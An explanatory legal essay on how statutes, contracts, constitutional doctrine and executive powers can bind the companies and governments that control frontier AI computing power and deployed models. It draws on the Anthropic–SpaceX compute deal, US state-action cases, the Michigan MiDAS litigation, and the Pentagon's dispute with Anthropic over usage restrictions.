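# How the law can bind those who control frontier AI computing power and deployed AI systems

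## Who controls frontier computing power and AI systems, and what it means to bind them

Frontier computing power is the stock of specialised chips, massed in large data centres, on which companies train and run the most capable general-purpose AI models. A small number of companies and governments decide what those chips compute and what the resulting systems may do. The word "controller" covers all of them: a person, company or state body that can decide what frontier computing power does, or what a deployed AI system may do. (European data-protection law uses the same word for whoever decides the purposes of processing personal data, which is a different thing.)

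A rule legally binds a controller if someone else can enforce it against the controller's will. A company's own safety policy may shape its conduct for years, but the company can rewrite it, so the policy is not binding unless some other law turns the promise into an obligation. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have their headquarters in the United States, so American law matters most, though European Union law and other legal systems matter where they reach further.

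### The five kinds of controller

The supply chain begins with chip sellers. Nvidia is the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own chips. A seller chooses its customers but mostly loses control of the hardware once it is sold. A compute provider owns or operates the data centre and can grant or cut off access to it. The developer trains the model, decides how it should behave and sets the terms of use. A deploying customer, such as a bank that builds a model into its call centre, chooses the tasks, the data and the tools the model can reach. Governments also buy AI systems, and they can forbid, license or tax them.

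These can be five separate parties, as a deal of May 2026 shows. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rented an entire data centre from SpaceX, whose AI unit makes the competing Grok models. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, in Memphis, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the standard AI chip). SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), dated 6 May, gives the same chip count. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing that SpaceX owns the chips. Nvidia sold the hardware, SpaceX owns and houses it, Anthropic decides which model runs on it, and a hospital or bank that buys Claude decides what Claude does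 there.

When Anthropic and SpaceX announced their infrastructure deal, Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the US administration because the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) had restricted the company's access to military projects, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul AI Anthropic încheie un acord cu SpaceX pentru infrastructură*.

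One company can also hold several of these roles, which makes it harder to draft a rule aimed at one of them. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at a second site, Colossus 2, while renting computing capacity to Anthropic, according to a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all Anthropic's suppliers, competitors, investors and customers at once, according to Forlini. SpaceX also rents computing power to the developer Reflection AI for $150 million a month, and *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) describes Nvidia as "on both sides of the trade". A duty on "the developer" would therefore apply to SpaceX for Grok 5 but not for Claude, even though both models may run on chips SpaceX owns.

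### Why computing power attracts regulation

Lawmakers who want a grip on AI could try to regulate data, algorithms or finished models instead. All of these are information, and information copies cheaply. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is easier to govern, and they give four properties as the reason:

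- It is detectable. Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in one place, and they draw a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep people away from it.
- It is quantifiable. Regulators can measure, report and verify amounts of computation.
- Few suppliers make it. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits, and newcomers cannot quickly add supply.

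Colossus 1 partly supports the claim about detection. The 300-megawatt site in Memphis was too large to hide, and critics soon complained about pollution from its gas turbines. It was harder for outsiders to tell how the computing power was being used. When the Anthropic deal became public, many observers concluded that SpaceX's AI unit was giving up on its own models. Willison called that a misconception because the unit was keeping Colossus 2 for itself, but in June he added a correction saying that Anthropic had booked capacity there too and that Google had also bought capacity from SpaceX. If close followers of the industry could not tell whose models were running where, a regulator could not tell by measuring power use either. It would need reports from the provider, the developer or both, and Sastry and colleagues propose requiring such reports.

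The same paper describes other weaknesses in controls on chips. Better algorithms and better chips let a developer reach a given capability with less hardware, some dangerous specialised models need little computation to begin with, and controls give people a reason to evade them. Training uses more computation than any other stage, but once it ends the model is a file, the kind of thing the paper describes as hard to restrict. Control over chips is therefore strongest before and during training, and it weakens with every copy of the model that leaves the data centre.

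### Four moments at which law can act

The law can act earliest by requiring permission beforehand. A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful, and American law requires one for nuclear power stations and new medicines. A duty to register or file a report is weaker, because only the paperwork is compulsory and the activity is lawful without permission. For AI hardware, the main working example is the export licence, which a seller needs before shipping certain advanced chips to certain countries. Licensing is attractive where the harm would be irreversible, but it requires officials to know in advance what to look for and gives them a great deal of power over who may compete. Sastry and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff, recommend compute-based controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

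Continuing duties, such as keeping records, testing, submitting to audits and reporting incidents, apply for as long as the activity goes on. Several statutes impose such duties above a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Older duties that were not written with AI in mind also apply to controllers. On 29 May 2026, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic contracts publicly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compares the two companies' filings, quotes the reply of 1 June, in which SpaceX argued that these were ordinary commercial contracts and that its business did not substantially depend on them, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. On that reading,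 SpaceX had no duty to file the contracts. Outsiders know them mainly through each company's summary.

An order to stop comes after somebody notices a danger or a breach. A court can issue one, as can an agency if a statute gives it that power. The order's usefulness depends almost entirely on speed, because it prevents very little once the developer has finished the training run or published the model.

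After harm occurs, courts award damages to victims, regulators impose fines, and judges can send individuals to prison for crimes. The prospect of paying should make a company careful beforehand, and for ordinary accidents it often does. This incentive fails for extreme losses because a company can lose no more than everything it owns. A loss ten times larger than its assets costs the company no more than a loss equal to them.

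### The kinds of law, and three terms

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In American usage, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers granted by statute, and a court can strike it down if the agency exceeds those powers. Judge-made law, or common law, develops as courts follow earlier decisions. Much of the American law on negligence and contract began this way. These differences determine who can undo a rule. A legislature can repeal a statute and can usually override judge-made law, while an agency under a new president can start rewriting its predecessor's regulations without a vote in Congress. A constitution overrides all three. An EU "regulation", such as the AI Act, is legislation that applies directly in every member state and is much more like an American statute than an American regulation.

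Pre-emption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute overrides a state statute that conflicts with it. Congress can also displace state law expressly, or by regulating a field so thoroughly that courts infer it meant to exclude state law. If Congress has passed no law on a subject, state laws on that subject are usually not pre-empted.

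An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A party that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose fines that grow by the day or, for individuals, jail. Courts can grant injunctions provisionally, before a full trial.

Standing is the legal interest a person must show before a court will hear their claim. In US federal courts, the claimant needs a concrete injury of their own that the defendant's conduct caused and a ruling would probably remedy. Someone who fears that a new model endangers everybody will usually fail this test because the fear is not particular to them. State courts and other countries have their own rules, which are sometimes looser.

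### Five questions to ask of any constraint

A rule can look formidable on paper and do nothing to the controller it seems to address. Five questions sort the cases:

1. Whom does it bind? American constitutional rights, for instance, restrain governments and only rarely companies, under a doctrine with the name "state action".
2. Who may invoke it: a regulator, an injured person, a business partner, anyone at all?
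3. When does it take effect, and is there a deadline for using it?
4. What is the sanction, and is it large beside what the controller gains by ignoring the rule?
5. Can anyone enforce it, given where the company, its assets and its machines are?

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and now runs SpaceX, sued the company in 2024, claiming that it had put profit ahead of its founding purpose. He sought $150 billion and the reversal of a restructuring that had given the commercial arm more control. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing The Guardian, reported that a jury of nine in California took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge then dismissed his claims, and nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal. Peter Molk, a law professor at the University of Florida, thought the case might yet prompt the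 state attorneys general who had approved the restructuring to look at it again, so it could still matter who besides Musk may invoke the rule.

The exit clause in the contracts for Colossus provides a contrast. By October 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company may cancel on 90 days' notice, so the earliest exits fall in the spring or early summer of 2027. The clause binds only Anthropic and SpaceX, and no one else can invoke it, including regulators, Claude subscribers and residents of Memphis. Cancellation would be a severe sanction for both companies, though perhaps less so for SpaceX, which told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for the chips. Anthropic's prospectus lists a failure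 to secure enough computing power as a significant risk to its business. Because SpaceX owns the machines, it can end access without first going to court, though Anthropic could sue if the cancellation broke the contract.

The clause is unusual among Anthropic's large supply deals. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reported in mid-November that the contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly cannot be cancelled without a serious breach, and that neither Anthropic nor SpaceX was known to have given notice. Even so, the clause gives SpaceX, a private supplier, a quick and credible way to cut off a frontier developer's computing power. Few public authorities have a comparable power, and SpaceX need not use its power in the public interest.

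### A hypothetical developer

Percentages and penalties are easier to understand when applied to a company. Suppose a developer has its headquarters in the United States and a turnover of $20 billion a year. It trains its models in another country, in a data centre rented from a provider that owns the chips. It sells the finished system to the public as a subscription and to a government ministry as a tool for officials.

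The hypothetical developer is a large company but no longer an extreme one. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A fine of one per cent of the hypothetical developer's annual turnover would be $200 million, and its daily turnover is about $55 million. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. At the same ratio, the hypothetical developer would spend nearly $10 billion a year on computing power, or a little over $26 million a day, so a $200 million fine would equal about a week of that spending.

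Legal authority over the system is divided. The United States has authority over the developer and its officers. The country that hosts the data centre has authority over the building, the chips and the provider, which can switch the chips off. The ministry is bound by its own country's constitution and procurement rules, which do not automatically bind its supplier. If the ministry belongs to a foreign state, an American court may hear a claim against the developer from a person the system harms, but refuse to hear one against the ministry.

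## Why constitutional rights bind governments but rarely companies

Most rights in the US Constitution apply only against the government. The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law", and the Fourteenth binds the states. A person who wants to assert free speech or due process (fair notice and a hearing before the government takes something away) against a developer must therefore first show that the developer's conduct counts as the government's own, which lawyers call state action. The main exception is the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery, which binds everyone.

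The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run the public-access channels on Time Warner's cable system in Manhattan. The non-profit broadcast a film that criticised it, and later barred the film's two producers from its services. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the non-profit was a private actor and that the First Amendment did not limit its choice of speakers. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion gives three examples of when a private body counts as a state actor: when it performs a function that traditionally only government has performed, when government compels it to act, and when it acts jointly with government.

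### Public functions

The public-function test goes back to *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the houses, streets and sewers of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, and paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. Alabama convicted Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, of trespass after she handed out religious literature there and refused to leave. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, by five votes to three according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. It held that "ownership does not always mean absolute dominion", and that the more an owner opens property to the public for his own advantage, the more the public's rights limit him.

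Later cases largely rejected that reasoning, which might otherwise have covered a chatbot open to anyone with an internet connection. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania power company had cut off a customer's electricity without the notice and hearing that she said due process required. The Supreme Court held that the company was not a state actor, even though it was heavily regulated and had at least a partial monopoly.

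*Halleck* collects the results of such cases. Running elections and running a company town are traditional, exclusive public functions, but supplying electricity, operating nursing homes, providing special education and even defending poor people in criminal trials are not. The function must be one that only government has traditionally performed, so it is not enough that government also performs it or that it benefits the public. A government licence, contract, subsidy or monopoly does not turn a company into a state actor. Nor does detailed regulation, because otherwise every new safety rule would make the companies it covers subject to the constitution. Training a large language model clearly fails the test, since governments have never been the only ones to do it.

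According to a footnote in *Halleck*, a private party may count as a state actor when the government outsources a constitutional duty to it. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a state hired a private doctor to provide the medical care it owed its prisoners. The Supreme Court treated the doctor as a state actor because the prisoners had no other doctor to go to and the state could not escape its duty by contracting it out.

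### Joint action and government pressure

State funding and close dealings with the government are not enough to establish joint action. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), New York nursing homes decided to move patients to places offering less care, while the state paid most of the bills. The patients lost because the homes and their doctors had made the decisions on medical grounds. The state would have been responsible only if it had coerced the homes or encouraged them so strongly that the choice was really the state's. By contrast, in *Brentwood Academy* (2001) the justices treated Tennessee's nominally private school sports association as part of the state, because public schools made up 84 per cent of its members and public officials were closely entwined in its running.

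Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it in order to suppress someone else's speech. If they do, the speaker usually has a better case against the officials than against the company. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. The commission had not formally banned any books, but the publishers sued it and won. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered insurers leniency on unrelated breaches if they dropped gun-rights groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed.

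The same rule would protect the users of an AI model if a regulator privately told its developer to stop the model from discussing a political subject. But it is hard to prove that official pressure caused a company's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who blamed federal officials for the removal of their social-media posts lacked standing to sue, because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and the claimants could not link particular decisions to official pressure.

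### A developer refuses a political group

Suppose the hypothetical developer closes the account of a lawful political group because its executives dislike the group's views. Under *Halleck*, the group has no First Amendment claim. *Lights, Camera, State Action*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, says *Halleck* largely foreclosed such claims against platforms like Twitter. There is no obvious reason to treat a chatbot differently.

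The answer could change if the government were involved. If an official used threats to demand the closure, the group could sue the official. If a city ran a public consultation through the model and shut the group out, the city would be responsible for the viewpoint discrimination, whoever wrote the software.

Other law gives the group little protection. Its contract probably lets the developer close accounts more or less at will. Federal law bans discrimination by race, religion or national origin in public accommodations such as hotels and restaurants, but it doesn't cover politics. A state constitution can go further than the federal one. California's protects some speech in privately owned shopping centres, and the US Supreme Court allowed this in *PruneYard* (1980), but a California appeals court refused to extend the rule to YouTube in 2022.

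### A model decides benefit claims

A person whose benefits depend on a machine is in a stronger position, and Michigan offers an unusually well-documented example. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million system that cross-checked claimants' records to look for fraud. It ran on fixed logic trees, so it was much cruder than a modern AI model. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) describes how a flagged claimant had ten days to answer a multiple-choice questionnaire, which often never arrived or went to a dormant account. If the claimant did not reply, the system made a finding of fraud. It made over 22,000 such findings, and 93 per cent of them were wrong. People lost wages, tax refunds and in some cases their homes, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), decided by the Sixth Circuit,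 the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, the claimants argued that no human being took part in the fraud determination.

The agency plainly owed these people due process. These people also sued its suppliers, FAST Enterprises, which had built the system, and CSG Government Solutions, which had managed the project. The claims were brought under section 1983, a federal statute that allows claims against anyone who violates constitutional rights while acting under state law. Both companies said the agency was the one at fault.

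Judge David Lawson, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, ruled in December 2020 that a company would be answerable if it took an active part, but not if it merely advised an agency. He was unpersuaded by FAST's argument that it had followed the state's instructions. In 2021, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, he again rejected the companies' claim that they were not state actors, and refused to dismiss the case before trial. The evidence showed that the state had relied on CSG to develop the tender for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", and that FAST had configured almost all of the system and built the templates for its notices.

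In 2023, the Sixth Circuit gave two agency supervisors qualified immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (reproduced by FindLaw). This defence protects officials unless earlier law clearly forbade what they did. By then only four claimants remained, and the agency had sent each of them notices and offered an appeal before it took any money. However, the District Court had recorded in 2020 that one of the four insisted she never received any notices, and that those for two others went to addresses where they no longer lived. The claims against the two companies were still pending. Private suppliers do not get qualified immunity. They have a narrower defence of good faith, which Judge Lawson had refused to FAST because Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims. A contractor can therefore be more exposed than the officials who hired it, but these are pre-trial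 rulings by one judge and do not establish a settled rule.

It is also unclear how far constitutional rights would bind a frontier developer. Crawford and Schultz want courts to treat AI suppliers as state actors when their systems provide the core logic of a government decision, but not when they sell something like a word processor. In a footnote, they accept that their argument does not cover general-purpose AI, which is what frontier developers sell. A developer that gives an agency access to a model and lets the agency write the instructions looks like the word-processor company. If the developer sends engineers to set the decision rules and draft the letters to claimants, it looks much more like FAST.

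Section 1983 covers only people acting under state law, so a claimant against a federal agency cannot rely on it. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court also refused to let an inmate seek damages for an alleged constitutional violation from a company that ran a federal halfway house. Someone challenging a federal agency could still ask a court to correct the agency's conduct, but would need some other law to recover money from the developer.

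Suing the government is more dependable than suing the company. When teachers in Houston challenged software that scored their performance, its maker, SAS, let only one expert inspect it, at the company's office and on a company laptop, with pen and paper for notes. Crawford and Schultz point out that this secrecy helped the teachers' case against the school district, because nobody could check the scores. The district settled and stopped using the software, while SAS faced no constitutional liability.

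### An agency buys an analysis of citizens

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police need a warrant for most searches of private records. For decades, the third-party doctrine left a wide gap in that protection. Under the doctrine, a person who voluntarily gives information to a company loses any privacy claim when the government obtains it. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, traces the doctrine to two 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers.

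The Supreme Court has since narrowed it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of location records from a phone company. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police hunting a bank robber had obtained location data from Google with a "geofence" warrant, which covers devices near a place at a given time. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the case concerned only a few hours of data. Six of the nine justices found that this was a search. They left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss, a law firm.

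Neither case involved a purchase. An agency that pays a willing seller compels nobody, and the wording of *Chatrie* supports both sides of the argument about whether that matters. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) quotes Justice Kagan's statement that police intrude on a person's privacy "when they demand the information", and an agency that buys data does not demand it. But she also rejected the idea that phone users share data which "then can be freely passed on to the government", as The Daily Signal reported. If the privacy interest belongs to the user, the company should not be able to sell it. The second reading fits the Court's reasoning better, though the first is easier for an agency to defend.

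In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy commercially available data. The House of Representatives passed a bill against such purchases in 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. After *Chatrie*, Don Bell of The Constitution Project, an advocacy group, told CyberScoop that Congress still needed to outlaw buying data without a warrant.

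An AI developer that holds location records could use a model to infer who attends which political meetings, then sell the list to a government agency, which would find it more useful than the raw data. Courts generally do not apply the Fourth Amendment to what private parties discover on their own initiative and hand over, but they do apply it when a private party searches as the government's agent. An analysis that the agency commissions is therefore much riskier for the agency than a finished product that anyone can buy.

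In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected an argument the agency might make, that it received only inferences. Police had pointed a thermal imager at a house and deduced from the heat that someone was growing cannabis inside. But the imager itself had revealed something private about the home, and the Court has not held that analyzing lawfully obtained data counts as a search on its own. This is the gap that matters most for AI, because a capable model can draw sensitive conclusions from records that each reveal little.

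The developer has no Fourth Amendment duty to the citizens, though other laws may restrain it. For example, the Stored Communications Act limits what communications providers may voluntarily give the government, but the Act does not cover many data brokers, and its application to chatbot companies is uncertain.

### Should powerful controllers owe constitutional duties?

Some people find these results perverse. A small town council must respect free speech and due process, and a company with more influence over public life than most councils need not. The argument for extending constitutional duties to the most powerful private controllers runs roughly as follows:

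1. They perform public functions.
2. The people they affect cannot leave.
3. No other law reaches them.
4. A body of which all this is true should owe the duties that government owes, whoever owns it.

The first premise uses "public function" ambiguously. AI companies do things that matter to the public, but so do newspapers and supermarkets, and few people want judges to hold those to the Bill of Rights. The legal test requires a function exclusive to government, and under that test the premise is false for nearly everything a developer does. A commentator in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that hardly any function will pass, because government outsources so much. An unfortunate consequence is that the more the state contracts out, the fewer functions remain exclusively its own. Drawing on *West*, Crawford and Schultz sensibly propose asking whether the particular person could have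 obtained the service elsewhere. That would help the unemployed claimant in Michigan, but not a chatbot subscriber who can choose among several competing products.

This also largely answers the second premise. Subscribers can switch providers or download a model that its developer has published. People who never signed up, such as benefit claimants, job applicants and those monitored by a surveillance product, cannot leave. Customers of computing power are a harder case because there are few suppliers, but a developer that loses its data centre can rely on its contracts and competition law. Moreover, the customer in *Jackson* lost even though her electricity company had a monopoly over much of its territory.

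*Halleck* itself counts against the third premise, because it stresses that the non-profit remained subject to state law and to its contracts. Legislatures can require a developer to give notice, reasons and an appeal, and can amend the rule if it works badly, whereas a constitutional ruling is much harder to correct. The reply is that legislatures have often not acted, and that the constitution sometimes blocks them when they do.

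In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited the freedom of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back for fuller analysis, but the majority reasoned that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and orders posts under its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve a better balance of views. If the same reasoning covers a model's answers, a court that imposed viewpoint neutrality on a developer would be restricting the developer's own speech. A statute that did so would have the same problem, which weakens the advice to leave the matter to legislatures. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether the protection still holds when a company hands its moderation decisions to an AI system, and that question remains open.

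Companies can thus invoke constitutional rights against the government without having to respect those rights themselves. Anthropic has invoked the First Amendment against the Pentagon, and developers could raise free-speech objections to licensing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns lawmakers that a licensing scheme must also respect developers' due process rights. The American Constitution Society, a liberal lawyers' group, complains in its article on *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* that free-speech law strongly protects property owners but only weakly protects people who need someone else's property to speak.

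The fourth premise is stronger for some rights than for others. It is weak for viewpoint neutrality, because a developer cannot train a model without deciding how it should answer political questions, and a neutrality rule would make the developer help lawful extremists write their leaflets. It is stronger for notice, reasons and a hearing, which take away nobody's speech and which the Michigan claimants said they lacked. The argument is therefore persuasive where a company helps government decide about people who cannot go elsewhere, and accepting it there would extend *West* and the Michigan rulings only modestly. A statute would be a better way to protect ordinary customers.

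### The European approach

European courts are more willing to let fundamental rights affect disputes between private parties. The classic German case is *Lüth* (1958). Erich Lüth had called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, a director who had made Nazi propaganda, and a civil court ordered Lüth to stop. The Federal Constitutional Court reversed the order, holding that judges must interpret private law in light of basic rights. Lawyers call this indirect horizontal effect, meaning that the right changes what contract or tort law requires of private parties without binding them directly.

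The political group with the closed account would have a real case in Germany. In May 2019 the Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore the page of Der III. Weg, a small far-right party, for the period of the European elections. The order was temporary, and the judges compared the harm on each side without deciding who was right. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court held that Facebook may set stricter standards than the criminal law does, but must tell users when it removes a post and give them a chance to respond. The court based these duties, which are close to due process, on the law of standard contract terms.

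Only a state can be the defendant under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, but a state can breach the Convention by failing to protect people from other people or companies. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private company had monitored an employee's messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found against Romania because its courts had not properly weighed his privacy against the company's interests. But in *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), campaigners turned away by a private shopping centre lost because they could reach the public in other ways. The court said the result could be different if a private owner's ban destroyed the right to free expression altogether, and gave the example of a company town, citing *Marsh*.

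European Union law can bind companies directly. In *Egenberger* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a job applicant to invoke the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights' ban on religious discrimination in a claim against an employer linked to a Protestant church. In everyday practice, legislation constrains companies more often than the Charter does. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, whether a bank or a benefits office makes them. A European claimant in the position of Michigan's unemployed would therefore not need to prove that the software company was part of the state.

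The outcome of applying rights to disputes with companies is uncertain, because companies have rights too, including a freedom to conduct a business under the EU Charter, and a court that balances the competing rights can rule for either side. A judgment from the European Court of Human Rights also usually comes years after the event, and it is then up to the losing state to change how its law treats the company.

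## Government power over private developers, and its limits

The US Constitution rarely restrains private developers, but it does limit the president's power to command or punish them. The president can give companies orders only with authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution itself. Courts still turn to Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills, to decide whether he has that authority.

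### Youngstown's three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of steel for weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power when it rewrote labour law in 1947.

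Judges now rely less on the majority opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done about them:

1. Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, because he has Congress's powers as well as his own.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on the circumstances.
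3. The act goes against what Congress has decided. The president can then rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot take away, and he usually loses.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. A president who sent officials to run the Colossus data centres without a statute authorizing it would be in much the same position as Truman. The categories help less when a statute is vague, because each side then claims that it supports them. This difficulty usually arises with AI because Congress has never given the president general control over frontier models, so government lawyers look for authority in older laws written for other purposes.

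### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, so Truman could have used it when he seized the steel mills in 1952. It contained a procedure for taking property, but his lawyers told the Supreme Court that this was too cumbersome for the crisis. The Act's main power today lets the government make a company accept orders that the government considers necessary for national defence, and fill them before any others. The government can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to matter to a frontier developer, but the prison term would matter to its executives.

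President Trump used the Defense Production Act in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. In October 2023 President Biden used a separate power under the Act, which lets the government gather information about industry, to require AI developers to report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the Act authorized that requirement.

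The Act applies well to computing power because data centres sell it as a service, and the Pentagon could order a large block of it ahead of the provider's other customers. The Act also shields a company from damages if complying forces it to break a contract. If SpaceX filled a government order with chips that Anthropic had booked, Anthropic would probably have no claim against SpaceX for the lost computing time.

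The Act fits models less well. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would answer that Congress did not mean to let suppliers escape the Act by writing their own terms. That answer is fairly strong when the restriction exists only in a contract, but much weaker when the developer has trained the model to refuse, because the government would then be ordering the company to train a new model. The company could also object on free-speech grounds. No court has decided these questions. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

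### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block, prohibit or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

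The president could probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop an American developer from selling access to its models to a foreign company under sanctions. The Act would be much harder to use in a dispute between the government and an American developer over an American contract. The president might argue that the developer's foreign shareholders bring it under the Act, which covers property in which foreigners have "any interest", but nobody has tested that theory on a frontier developer. Congress also exempted informational materials such as films and publications, and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover a chatbot's answers or a model that anyone can download.

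The Supreme Court has recently read emergency statutes narrowly. In December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, it refused to let the president deploy the National Guard around Chicago while the litigation continued, because the government had not shown that the statute he cited applied. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held 6–3 that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six majority justices added that Congress must grant so large an economic power clearly, not in general words.

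A president who relied on the word "regulate" to create a licensing scheme for AI training would face the same objection. The tariff ruling matters less for powers that Congress spelled out, such as blocking a foreign transaction or excluding a supplier from government contracts. It therefore gave Anthropic little help when the administration acted against the company a week later.

### Two refused uses

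US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into the department's work. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), this was an "other transaction" agreement, a type of prototype contract exempt from many ordinary procurement rules.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, little of which the parties disputed. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without human control. The ban was only a contract term, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon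 used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The Pentagon had nevertheless given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

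Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its procurement, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because Claude cannot be both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so its reach over AI models remains untested.

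Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a post on Truth Social, to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped an aircraft maker with a military contract from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

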